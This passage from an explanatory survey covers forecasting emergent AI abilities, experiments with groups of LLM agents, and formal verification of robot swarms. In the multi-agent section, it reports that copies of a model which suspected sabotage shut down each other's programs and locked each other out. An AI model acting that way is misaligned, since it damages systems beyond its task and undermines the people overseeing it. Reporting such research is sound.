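They estimate k, α and C from many fine-tuned models. They then extend the curve down to the few examples in a prompt to predict the take-off point for models without fine-tuning.

To test this, they used saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when larger models in the same family, OpenLLaMA, would start to improve on four benchmarks. Each prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true point (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). They then left out the stronger copies to see how far ahead the method would still work. It worked up to 4.3 times the training computation for MMLU, 3.9 times for GSM8K (mathematical word problems), 2.3 times for CoLA (grammar) and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA.

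They also tried a harder test, the programming benchmark APPS, on which Meta's LLaMA 2 model with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16 per cent of problems. They predicted that the ability would emerge at a loss about 0.15 nats lower, which they estimated would take a model with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They could not check this prediction. If 0.15 nats separate 70 billion parameters from 325 billion, then 0.1 nats is a wide margin, because an error of that size could put the predicted model size wrong by a factor of two or more.

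Developers have made larger jumps in scale than the method can cover. Training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took about 13 times as much computation as training the 13-billion-parameter version, three times the method's best range.

### How steady are the trends?

Loss usually falls predictably as models grow, so many forecasts first predict loss from the amount of computation, then predict the score on a task from the loss. The second prediction often fails. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them. On the other 28, as models improved, scores fell, changed direction, rose suddenly, were too noisy to predict or showed no trend.

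Small changes in method could reverse a conclusion. On the question-answering test CoQA, which of two training datasets looked better depended on whether loss was measured on web text or program code. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean trend in another. In one case, a trend seemed to be missing only because the models' losses were too similar to show it.

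Other researchers have had more success. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the intermediate stage and predict accuracy directly from the amount of training. For models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. It extrapolated better than the two-stage method, in which errors compound. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that forecasts scores from the losses on individual tokens, without assuming a particular shape for the curve. Across 66 tasks, it outperformed the usual logistic curve by 44 per cent on average.

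These results are compatible with the 39 per cent figure, because a law can hold for popular benchmarks and one carefully controlled family of models but fail for other tasks. The 44 per cent improvement is over a method with known weaknesses, so it doesn't show that the remaining errors are small enough for a safety decision.

Predictions about large models can fail partly because the small models behind them were poorly tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, estimated scaling laws for loss from models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They found no usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings for each size, and got an accurate one only with 256. Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1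 per cent at 134 million. They still warn that extrapolation compounds small errors, and they rely on small experiments more for qualitative conclusions, such as which of two designs works better as models grow.

### What to test before a larger training run

A developer planning a larger model can start with the abilities that would change the model's safety case, such as breaking into computer systems. For each ability, the developer can score existing models both on complete tasks and on a more gradual measure, such as the number of steps they get right. If the gradual score is rising while the models still fail every complete task, the developer should expect successes later, and can roughly estimate when by calculating the chance of getting every step right.

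If both scores are flat, the developer can fine-tune the existing models on increasing numbers of examples. A prediction that the ability is still far off is reassuring only for a model trained with about two to four times as much computation. To cover a thirteenfold increase like GPT-3's, the developer would need two forecasts at the method's longest range or five at its shortest, most of them during the training run. This is feasible because partly trained models can stand in for smaller finished ones. Du et al. and Snell et al. both found that models with the same loss have similar scores if they were trained on the same text.

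When a small model fails to show an ability, developers also need to repeat the training with different random seeds. Suppose one seed in five would produce the ability. A developer who trains three small models then has about an even chance of seeing it in none of them (0.8³ ≈ 51 per cent), and with ten models the chance is still 11 per cent. A large model will probably be more likely to show the ability, but the developer can usually afford to train only one, so a sound forecast would give the probability that the ability appears and estimate how strong it would be.

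None of this helps with abilities that nobody has thought to test. Fine-tuning needs examples of the task, and Wei and colleagues pointed out that we probably don't know all the tasks that models can do. Snell and colleagues say fine-tuning may also be less informative when a task combines many skills, as the work of LLM agents often does. For such abilities, the developer may have to wait to test the finished model before giving it tools or access to other systems.

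## What appears only when many AI agents interact?

Testing one model does not show what many copies of it will do together. Researchers have therefore begun to compare LLM agents in groups with the same agents on their own. Without this comparison, they could mistake what each agent would have done anyway for an effect of interaction. In one experiment, agents could name any letter of the alphabet and earned points when their choices matched. The groups consistently settled on A, but this is not good evidence that interaction produced a convention, because single agents overwhelmingly chose A before they had met any others.

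### Conventions and biases

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran that test and a harder one that used ten letters, none of them A. Each group had 24 copies of one model. At every step, two randomly chosen agents each named a letter without seeing the other's choice. They gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent could see its last five encounters, but its instructions did not mention a group.

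The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, with 20 to 40 runs for each. Groups of every model came to agree on a single letter, and all but the oldest model did so by round 15. Groups of 200 took about as many rounds as groups of 24. Nobody assigned a letter and no agent was trying to unite the group, so the agreement is emergent in the broad sense. However, it has little to do with language models. Agents in the naming game, a much older mathematical model, only remember words and try to match them, and they reach agreement along a similar curve.

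To study which letter wins, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, consistent with a coin toss, and the other models showed no significant preference either. Yet over 40 runs, the groups of each model favoured one letter. The researchers conclude that a collective bias can arise among agents that have no bias individually.

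The paper's own data support a narrower claim, because they show that individual agents do have a bias, but only once they have a history. A Llama 3.1 agent that has matched on Q and then meets a partner playing M switches to M 94 per cent of the time. In the reverse case, it switches from M to Q only 84 per cent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, its chance of choosing M at the third encounter is 56 per cent. M then appears in more of the successful encounters, which makes agents still more likely to choose it. An engineer could find this bias by giving one agent an invented history and testing it on its own.

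A control experiment could show how much the group adds to the bias. We could measure how a single agent responds to every possible memory, write a simple program that chooses letters with those probabilities, and let 24 copies play. If M won about as often, the individual responses and the pairing rule would fully explain the bias. With two letters and five remembered encounters, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 full memories to test, which is feasible. With ten letters, there are 100⁵, or ten billion. Even in a game this simple, testing a component in every situation that a group might create soon becomes impractical.

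After a group had agreed on one letter, Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn the convention by adding agents that always played the other. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 per cent, which is one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. Experiments with people had suggested a tipping point of about 25 per cent. The range probably exaggerates the differences between models, because the Llama 3 agents, which had the lowest figure, remembered three encounters instead of five and played in larger groups. But the share also depended on which letter the group had started with, so an engineer could not rely on a single percentage to work out how many hostile agents a group can withstand.

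### Hundreds of programs in a dilemma

Agents lose nothing by agreeing on a letter. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which each player's interests conflict with the group's. In the public goods game, each of n players has one unit to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all the players. Each player ends up with 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. But a player who contributes gets only 2/n of that unit back, so a player always ends up with more by keeping it.

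The other two games have the same tension. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half of the players contribute. In the shared resource game, players harvest a stock that grows back unless they take too much and permanently exhaust it.

The players were programs written in advance by language models. Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. The instructions asked for either a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic", or a selfish one. Each model wrote 512 programs per attitude for each game. Using programs makes groups of hundreds practical, and engineers can read the programs before using them, but the players cannot talk or rethink their strategies during a game.

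In one experiment, 512 simulated users each chose a model and an attitude, and tended to copy other users who earned more. The researchers carried out 100 runs for each game and group size. By the end, collective attitudes and total welfare were both much lower in the larger groups. The welfare figures run from 0 for the worst possible total to 100 for the best:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
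|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |

Some of this decline comes from the rules of the games. In a public goods game with four players, each unit a player contributes returns 0.5 to that player, but with 64 players it returns only 0.03. Players who cared about their own earnings would therefore contribute less in the larger group, whether or not a language model had written their strategies. Chance also favours cooperation in small groups. If half of all users are collective, about one in sixteen groups of four will have only collective members, and those groups will do very well and attract imitators. A group of 64 will almost never have only collective members. A fairer test of size would keep the return at 0.5 in both groups by multiplying contributions by 32 in the larger one, although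 cooperation would then be worth far more to the group as a whole.

A second experiment, without imitation, gives clearer evidence. Willis and colleagues mixed each model's collective and selfish programs in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with 200 runs for every mixture. In the shared resource game, Gemini's programs did well in groups of four, whatever the mixture. In groups of 64, welfare was only 50 even when every program was collective, a failure that a developer testing only groups of four would have missed. Claude's and GPT's collective programs kept welfare high at every size, so the game alone cannot explain Gemini's failure.

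The programs' average behaviour was also a poor predictor of how groups behaved. Willis and colleagues ran every program against all 5,461 possible histories of a short game with four players. In the public goods game, Gemini's collective programs contributed 39 per cent of the time, compared with 67 or 68 per cent for the other two models. Yet Gemini's groups held up best as the share of selfish programs grew, because its selfish programs kept contributing until the final round. The average counts rare histories as much as common ones, so it can rank the models in the wrong order.

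### Changing who sees whom

Neither study can fully separate the effects of the agents from those of their interactions, because changing the model or the size of the group changes several things at once. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, kept the agents fixed and varied only what they could see. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, played six games of 20 rounds each. By default, each agent saw its own history and one line about the group's last result. They then added up to 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions. They ran each setting 12 times, for 1,080 runs in total.

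More links between agents helped, or made no clear difference, in the three games where agents did well by agreeing or sharing discoveries. One of these was a version of the number-guessing game from Riedl's experiment. More links lowered welfare in the three games where private and shared interests conflicted. In the public goods game, groups did best when agents could not observe each other, because those who saw low contributions tended to lower their own.

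The pattern of links also mattered, but mainly in the games with conflicting interests. With 40 links, the worst pattern in all three was two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge, where welfare was 13 to 33 per cent lower than under the best pattern. Theories of human cooperation often predict the opposite, because clusters can protect cooperators from exploitation. Ilami and Heydari suggest that bad habits became entrenched in each cluster, though they tested too few patterns to rule out other explanations.

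Since the agents were identical, the links must have caused the differences. This does not show whether the agents had to influence each other. A further control could test this by showing each agent actions recorded in a different run, which would give it the same kind of information but no way to influence the agents it was watching. If contributions fell just as far, the cause would be each agent's tendency to imitate the numbers in its prompt, which we could measure in one agent. If contributions fell further with live partners, feedback between the agents would explain the additional fall.

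The contrast between the two sets of games is suggestive but not firm. A test that compared the games themselves gave p = 0.05. Six games can be divided into two sets of three in only 20 ways, so 0.05 was the lowest p-value the test could have produced. Ilami and Heydari present the contrast as a regularity in one population of agents and do not claim that it holds for other models.

### When extra agents help

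Companies mostly use groups of agents to get work done, and a group with more agents usually also has more computing power. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams of up to four the same computational budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Teams came in four arrangements:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
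- Centralised: a coordinating agent divides up the work and checks the results.
- Decentralised: the agents discuss the task with one another.
- Hybrid: the agents have a coordinator and can also talk to each other.

This gave 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, each with 20 to 100 tasks. On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but results varied widely. Centralised teams raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of 81 per cent. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, independent teams lowered the success rate from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent, a relative fall of 70 per cent.

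Judging by the records of the agents' work, the reason may be how easily each task divides. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. Making a wall in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, moving the stone and then making the wall, in that order. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although both were instantly available, and used up its budget on messages. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time.

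Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, argue that most research on agent teams is trial and error, because it does not separate the benefits of collaboration from those of extra resources. They propose a measure called collaboration gain,

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S,

where Φ_M is the team's performance and Φ_S is the best that a single agent can do with the same total budget. They treat a value above 1 as synergy. For the centralised teams on financial analysis, Γ is 63.1/34.9 = 1.81, and for the independent teams in Minecraft it is 0.30.

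But independent teams also beat single agents at financial analysis, by 57 per cent, so their Γ is 1.57 although their members never communicated. Most of the centralised teams' advantage therefore needed no interaction. The centralised teams' gain over the independent teams is only 1.81/1.57 ≈ 1.15. This comparison is the better test of emergence and is consistent with Fan and colleagues' demand for the strongest non-collaborative baseline.

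Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, judging by the text that the agents produced, rather than how much more often teams failed. Independent teams failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks on average and single agents on 53.4 per cent, so independent teams failed 1.18 times as often. The amplification figure had no significant relationship with performance once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination (p = 0.66).

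*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a limit on how far failures can multiply in a team whose agents work separately. Suppose each of n agents makes an error with probability p, independently of the others, and one uncaught error ruins the result. The team then fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is never more than n times p. For four agents that each err 10 per cent of the time, it is 34 per cent. If a coordinator catches three-quarters of the errors, p falls to 2.5 per cent and the team fails 9.6 per cent of the time, about as often as one unchecked agent. The paper calls Kim and colleagues' figures qualitatively consistent with this result. But four agents can multiply the failure rate by at most four, which confirms that 17.2 measures something else. Errors in this model only add up. They do not spread from agent to agent, as they did in the cascade among fifty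 agents, so a large team that exchanges messages could do much worse than the limit suggests.

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how well a team will do. It identified the best arrangement in 87 per cent of cases not used to build it, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. It was much weaker at predicting actual performance, accounting for 37 per cent of the variation in new cases. A version without any measures of coordination accounted for 36 per cent. An engineer could reasonably use the model to choose between arrangements, but not to promise a success rate.

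### Large teams at work

These experiments used teams of at most four, but AI companies now run far larger ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Two months later, Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof using general tools, a shared database and several layers of safety controls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published the same day, reported that the new model's proof took 30 hours.

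That is almost nine times as fast, but besides being more numerous, the agents ran on a newer model and had different tools, and a finished proof already existed. To find out what the extra agents contributed, Anthropic would have to give the same task and tools to a few dozen agents running the new model.

A formal proof is also unusually safe to produce with a thousand agents, because its correctness is compositional. If every step passes the checker and the final statement is the intended one, the proof is valid however the agents behaved while writing it. But the checker does not detect whether an agent misused its computer access in the process.

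Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on less orderly work and warns that harmless quirks in single agents may compound into harm across a system. A detailed Chinese summary, 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), gives many of the figures. In one experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266, while agents that worked separately found 21. But the agents sharing a forum produced about four times as much text and searched much more of the code. When Anthropic counted only flaws in directories that both groups had searched, the cost per flaw was about the same.

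The forum therefore did not make the agents more efficient at the same search. It seems to have changed where they looked, since only 12 flaws appeared on both lists and the team developed its own tools and specialists. Anthropic could test this by letting the separate agents search the same wider area with the same budget.

In another experiment, Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among several agents and compared the group with a control that many studies lack, a single agent that had all the facts. Even the best groups chose the right option only about 85 per cent of the time, less often than the single agent. Each group had the same facts in total as the single agent, so the groups' lower accuracy must have come from dividing the facts up and passing them on.

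Conflict appeared when agents had incompatible goals. 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！Anthropic：一个AI安全，一群AI未必* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, describes three copies of a model that each had to rewrite the same program in a different language and put it into service. None knew about the others. When their work kept disappearing, they assumed sabotage, shut down each other's programs and locked each other out. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, and 98 per cent of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

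An agent needs an opponent to fight like this, but the opponent may not have to be another agent. We could test one agent against a simple script that keeps replacing the agent's program. If the agent still suspected sabotage and retaliated, testing agents one at a time could reveal the dangerous tendency. The truces are more likely to require more than one agent, because a script cannot negotiate.

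### A separate science?

*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups of LLM agents need a science of their own. Earlier research mostly studied learning agents that started with no knowledge and learned to cooperate or compete through rewards. LLM agents start with habits learned from human text, and they adapt to a conversation without any lasting change to the model. Psychologists have long debated whether character or circumstances explain what people do, and many now study how the two interact. Ferrarotti and colleagues want researchers to study agents in the same way. They accept that much of an individual agent's behaviour comes from training, and reserve the term "second-order emergence" for what the collective does as a result of interaction.

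They call for causal experiments, measures from information theory and a "sociology of machines". The case for causal experiments is the strongest. Existing theory explains why groups reach conventions and why large groups struggle to share a resource, but it cannot predict that a model will choose M over Q once it has a history, or that one model's programs will ruin a resource in groups of 64. These behaviours depend on what each model learned in training, so researchers have to measure them again for every new model.

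Such experiments must treat the whole group as the unit of observation, because a change to one agent can alter what all the others do. Patients in a drug trial count as separate observations because one patient's pill does not affect another patient. Ilami and Heydari's 12 runs of ten agents, however, amount to 12 independent observations of a setting, not 120. Most of these experiments also use copies of a single model, whereas agents that meet on the internet will often come from different companies.

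Researchers can replay agents' interactions, which is a great advantage over studying people. They could return to the moment before a group settled on M, change one agent's choice and let the game continue. Because the agents choose partly at random, a single replay would show little, but comparing a few hundred replays with the change to a few hundred without it would show how much that choice mattered.

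## Can emergent behaviour be proved for any number of components?

The experiments on groups of AI agents each covered only a few group sizes, and however many sizes researchers test, a larger group may behave differently. A mathematical proof that covers every size can rule this out, and researchers have found ways to produce such proofs for simple robot swarms.

### Checking every possible run

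Model checking automatically checks a claim against everything a system could do. An engineer supplies a property that the system should have and a model that lists the system's possible states and the steps between them. A program called a model checker then explores every path through the model, whereas a simulation follows only one path at a time. If a path violates the property, the model checker prints that path as a counterexample. If no path does, the model has the property.

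Engineers usually write the property in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. The order in which these operators are combined matters. "Always eventually connected" means that a robot that loses contact with the swarm will always regain it. "Eventually always connected" means that from some moment on, the robot never loses contact. A robot that drifts away and comes back once an hour, forever, satisfies the first property but not the second.

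*Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Winfield, Sa and colleagues, 2005) applied this language to the alpha algorithm, which keeps robots together using only short-range radio. Each robot drives forward and counts the robots within range. If the count falls below a number α, the robot turns round. When the count recovers, it turns in a random direction, so that the swarm does not collapse in on itself. The researchers described one robot in logic, joined copies of the description with "and", and specified two properties they wanted the swarm to have. The first was that, however long the swarm runs, there will always be another moment when every robot has a neighbour. The second was that, from some point on, every robot always has at least k neighbours. They noted that even the second property does not guarantee that the swarm stays together, because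 a swarm split into separate groups of k + 1 robots could satisfy it.

In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), Dixon, Winfield and colleagues used a model checker to test whether the algorithm keeps every robot always eventually connected to at least one other. Their robots moved on a small square grid whose edges wrap round, and each could detect robots in the eight surrounding squares. The property held for two robots moving in step, but with three, the model checker found a counterexample. Two robots head north, one behind the other, while a third beside them heads south. After one step the third robot is out of range and turns round, but because all the robots move at the same speed, it follows the others north forever without catching up. The other two still have each other as neighbours, so neither turns back. Experiments had already revealed this flaw, which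 appears when only a single link joins a robot or group of robots to the rest of the swarm.

The result also depended on how the model treated time. When the robots moved one at a time, the property failed even for two robots, because a robot could lose contact and then have to wait before reacting. Model checking could not determine which timing was more realistic, so Dixon and colleagues had to judge that themselves. They chose simultaneous movement because the real robots check their connections several times during each movement.

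### The explosion of states

On a 5 by 5 grid, each robot in this model has 25 possible positions, four directions and two modes of movement, which makes 200 states. Two robots have 200² = 40,000 joint states, three have 8 million, and ten would have about 10²³. With simultaneous movement, the check took less than a second for two robots and up to an hour for three. If the time grows in proportion to the number of states, a computer 200 times as fast could handle only one more robot in the same time.

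This growth, known as the state explosion problem, limits the size of swarm that engineers can check directly. Even a successful check covers only one swarm size, and a real swarm shrinks whenever a robot breaks down.

### Every size at once

Parameterised verification is the problem of determining whether a property holds for every number of components. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in 1986 that this problem is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can give the right answer for every system and every property.

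*Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) sketches a short proof that no algorithm can always tell whether some number of identical components will reach a given state. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape divided into cells. A small program can simulate one cell. It stores the cell's symbol, whether the machine is currently at that cell and, if so, the machine's internal state, and it exchanges messages with the cells on either side. A row of n copies can then carry out any computation that needs no more than n cells. An algorithm that could tell whether any row, however long, ever reaches the state "finished" could therefore also tell whether any given computation ever finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

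This rules out a method that works for every system, but not a proof about a particular system or a method for a restricted class. In Esparza's construction, each copy must know which copies are its left and right neighbours. Crowds of identical, anonymous components are less powerful. If they communicate by broadcasting to everyone, an algorithm can always determine whether any component could reach a forbidden state in a crowd of any size. In the worst case, though, its running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Whether something happens infinitely often in these broadcasting crowds is undecidable, according to *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, a survey by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues.

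One way to cover every system size is to find a cutoff, a number of components beyond which adding more doesn't change whether the property holds. For components in a ring that pass around a token carrying no message, Bloem and colleagues report cutoffs between 2 and 5, whatever program the components run. For components that can only check whether some other component is in a given state, the cutoff is the number of states in the program plus two.

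*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) reports a cutoff of three robots for a version of the alpha algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid. The connection property held for two robots but failed for three, so it fails for every larger swarm. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes and checking three robots took 15 seconds, while a direct check of seven robots timed out. Some swarms have no cutoff, and for those the search may never end.

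### From a template to a threshold

Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, also published in 2015, look instead for an emergence threshold for one particular property. Below the threshold, the property may hold at some swarm sizes and fail at others. For the kind of swarm they allow, their procedure always finds either a threshold or a size from which the property always fails.

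The procedure starts with a template that all the robots share. It lists a robot's possible states, each made up of a position in a finite arena and some private memory, and the actions the robot may take in each state. A robot's next state depends on its current state, its own action, the environment and the set of actions that robots within range are taking. This set includes each action only once, however many robots take it. If we add a robot that starts in the same state as an existing one and copies everything it does, the others cannot detect the difference, so a larger swarm can do everything a smaller one can. Because the arena is finite, adding robots does not add new places, whereas Esparza's row of cells gets longer.

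The next step is to build an abstract model that represents swarms of every size. The property refers to a fixed number of robots, m. If the property is that any two robots end up connected, then m = 2, and following two is enough because all the robots are identical. The model records the exact states of these two. For the others, it records only which states are occupied, not how many robots occupy them. Suppose the others all start on one square and each then moves left or right. After one step, they occupy only the left square, only the right square, or both, whether there are ten of them or ten thousand.

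This makes the problem finite but not necessarily small. If each robot has 200 states, there are 2²⁰⁰ − 1 possible sets of occupied states, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, which is more than the number of joint states of 26 such robots. Many of these sets may be impossible to reach, however.

The abstract model can also repeat a cycle forever, even if each repetition needs a new robot, such as when another robot leaves the starting square for good each time. No finite swarm could do this. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore turn the model into a tree of possible histories and prune it. If the property has d nested temporal operators, they cut any branch that repeats a cycle d + 1 times, because further repetitions cannot change whether such a property holds. "Eventually always connected" has two nested operators, so they would cut a branch at the third repetition.

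They then count how many robots each remaining branch needs. For every state at every step, they compare the number of different states that robots came from with the number that robots go to next. If robots go to more states than they came from, the branch needs

extra robots = max(0, states out − states in).

In the example, the starting square has no way in and two ways out, so the branch needs two robots. Suppose the robots on the left square then split again, while those on the right stay together. The left square has one way in and two ways out, so the branch needs one more robot, making three. The procedure takes the largest total for any branch and adds the m robots that it follows individually. If m is 2 and no other branch needs more than three robots, the result would be 3 + 2 = 5.

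A swarm of this size can show every behaviour in the tree, so the property either holds for this swarm and all larger ones or fails for all of them. The last step is to run an ordinary model checker on a swarm of this size. If the property holds, the size is an emergence threshold.

### Beta aggregation on a 5 by 5 arena

Kouvaros and Lomuscio apply the procedure to the beta algorithm, an improved version of alpha. In their simplified description, a robot that loses contact with another counts how many of its neighbours can still detect the lost robot. If the count is less than β, it turns round. Otherwise, it makes a random 90-degree turn if it has gained neighbours and drives straight if not. The arena is a 5 by 5 grid that wraps round, robots can detect others one square away, and β is 0.

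The property is that every robot knows the swarm will eventually become connected and stay connected. In this logic, a robot "knows" something if it is true in every possible situation that looks the same to that robot as the current one. The procedure gives a size of 16, with 14 from the count and 2 from the robots followed individually. The property fails for 16 robots, so it also fails for every larger swarm.

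This result covers infinitely many swarms, which no number of simulations could do, but it shows only that the algorithm doesn't guarantee a stable cluster. The property requires every run to reach a point after which the swarm can never split up, so it fails if splitting up always remains possible in even one run. The robots might still stay together in nearly every run, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio's conclusion that they will not gather into a stable cluster goes further than the check supports.

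The result also depends on the wording of the first rule. Taken literally, the rule never applies when β is 0, because no count can be less than 0, and robots that never turn back could hardly be expected to stay together. If the model actually uses "at most β", a robot turns back when none of its neighbours can detect the lost one, and we learn much more about the algorithm from the failure.

The final check also requires a lot of computation. Sixteen robots can be arranged on 25 squares in 25¹⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²² ways, not counting their directions and memories. The paper states that a model checker "would return false", but it reports no running time and leaves implementing the procedure to future work. The result is plausible, because finding one counterexample is usually easier than proving that none exists, but confirming a property that held would have been much harder.

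### When robots choose at random

The methods so far treat unlikely and likely actions the same way. In *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2018) give each action a probability and study properties of the form "with probability at least p, this happens within k steps". In a large enough swarm, every action that could happen at a given step almost certainly does. They therefore use an abstract model in which all of these actions happen, and calculate the probability y that the property's condition is met. The property emerges in large swarms if y is greater than p, and doesn't if y is less than p. If they are equal, checking the smallest relevant swarm determines whether the property emerges.

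Lomuscio and Pirovano find a threshold by calculating how many robots it takes for at least one to follow each possible route, with high enough probability. Their example is a swarm of simulated ants that all start on the same square of a grid and must visit every square. Each ant marks its square, looks at the four neighbouring squares and moves to the one with the fewest marks, choosing at random in a tie. Marking, looking and moving take one step each.

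On a 3 by 3 grid that wraps round, seven steps allow two moves and a final mark. We can work out the thresholds by hand. An ant has four equally likely first moves. In a large swarm, other ants mark the other three neighbouring squares, which leaves the ant two unmarked squares to choose from on its second move. There are therefore 4 × 2 = 8 equally likely routes, and the probability that M ants between them follow all eight is

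P = Σ (−1)ʲ C(8, j) (1 − j/8)ᴹ, for j from 0 to 8,

where C(8, j) is the number of ways to choose j routes out of eight. This gives 94.3 per cent for 37 ants and 95.0 per cent for 38. The tool accordingly reported a threshold of 38 for a 95 per cent chance of covering the grid. It reported 16 for a 25 per cent chance and 51 for a 99 per cent chance. Fewer ants might be enough, because two routes lead to each of the far squares and the ants don't need to follow both. Lomuscio and Pirovano do not claim that their thresholds are the lowest possible.

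On a 5 by 5 grid with 13 steps, the thresholds ranged from 70 ants for a 25 per cent chance to 183 for 99 per cent, and the tool took 81 seconds to find each one. On a 10 by 10 grid with 31 steps, the tool took four seconds to show that a large enough swarm would have at least a 25 per cent chance of covering the grid, but it ran out of time before finding the threshold. An engineer designing a robot swarm would therefore not know how many robots to use.

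### The guarding game

Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024), extended the approach to agents that perceive the world through a neural network and choose their actions with an ordinary program. Their example is a colony in which each agent either guards or rests. Agents start with 3 points of health, can have at most 4, and die at 0. An agent loses 2 points when it guards and gains 1 when it rests while another agent guards. If no agent guards, every agent loses 3 points. The network takes an agent's health as input and outputs whether the agent volunteers to guard, though a volunteer may still rest. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning in games among four copies of the same agent.

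Kouvaros and colleagues first asked whether two agents could be alive after k steps. For k = 2, a colony of two is enough. For k = 3, 4 and 5, two agents fail and three succeed, so the emergence threshold is three. With one guard at a time, a colony of n agents loses 2 points per step and gains at most n − 1, a net change of at most n − 3. Two agents therefore lose at least one point per step between them, while three can break even. By taking turns, three agents could survive indefinitely if the network always has them volunteer at 3 or 4 points, but the proof covers only five steps. Kouvaros and colleagues consider only bounded time because the problem is undecidable for neural agents without a time limit.

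The threshold also saves a lot of computation. Checking six agents directly over four steps took more than an hour, but that check is unnecessary once the threshold is known to be three.

They then asked whether at least two agents are certain to survive, whatever the agents choose. The answer was no even after one step, because all the agents might rest, lose 3 points and die. A larger colony would not help, because Kouvaros and colleagues proved that in their model, too, a larger group can do everything a smaller one can. So if a guarantee about every possible run fails for a small group, it also fails for every larger one. Only possibilities can emerge as the group grows, such as three agents surviving by taking turns.

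This matters because engineers often use swarms on the assumption of safety in numbers. Dixon and colleagues mention a swarm algorithm for moving towards a beacon that typically needs at least five robots to work. In models like the guarding game, such a benefit could not be guaranteed for every run. It could be expressed as a probability, as it was for the ants, but only if we know how likely each choice is.

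### What the proofs assume

All these methods assume that the components are copies of one template, or at most of a few. An engineer can still make the proof cover small differences between robots by letting the template do anything that any of the robots might do, but the model checker may then report failures that no real robot could cause.

The assumption that agents cannot count is more serious. In the threshold methods, an agent can respond to a neighbour sending a message, but not to how many neighbours are sending it. The error cascade among fifty agents does not fit this form, because each agent's risk depended on how many of its contacts already had the error. The properties have a similar limit, since each refers to a fixed number of robots. The cloakroom rule that at most 10 per cent of the swarm may stand still cannot be written this way, because it refers to a share of the swarm.

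These models also allow any number of robots to share a square. A proof about every swarm of 16 or more on a 5 by 5 arena therefore covers a thousand robots on 25 squares, and the 183 ants average more than seven to a square. Real robots take up room, so these models leave out jams like those in the cloakroom. Proofs about such models need support from simulations and trials with real robots, particularly at high densities.

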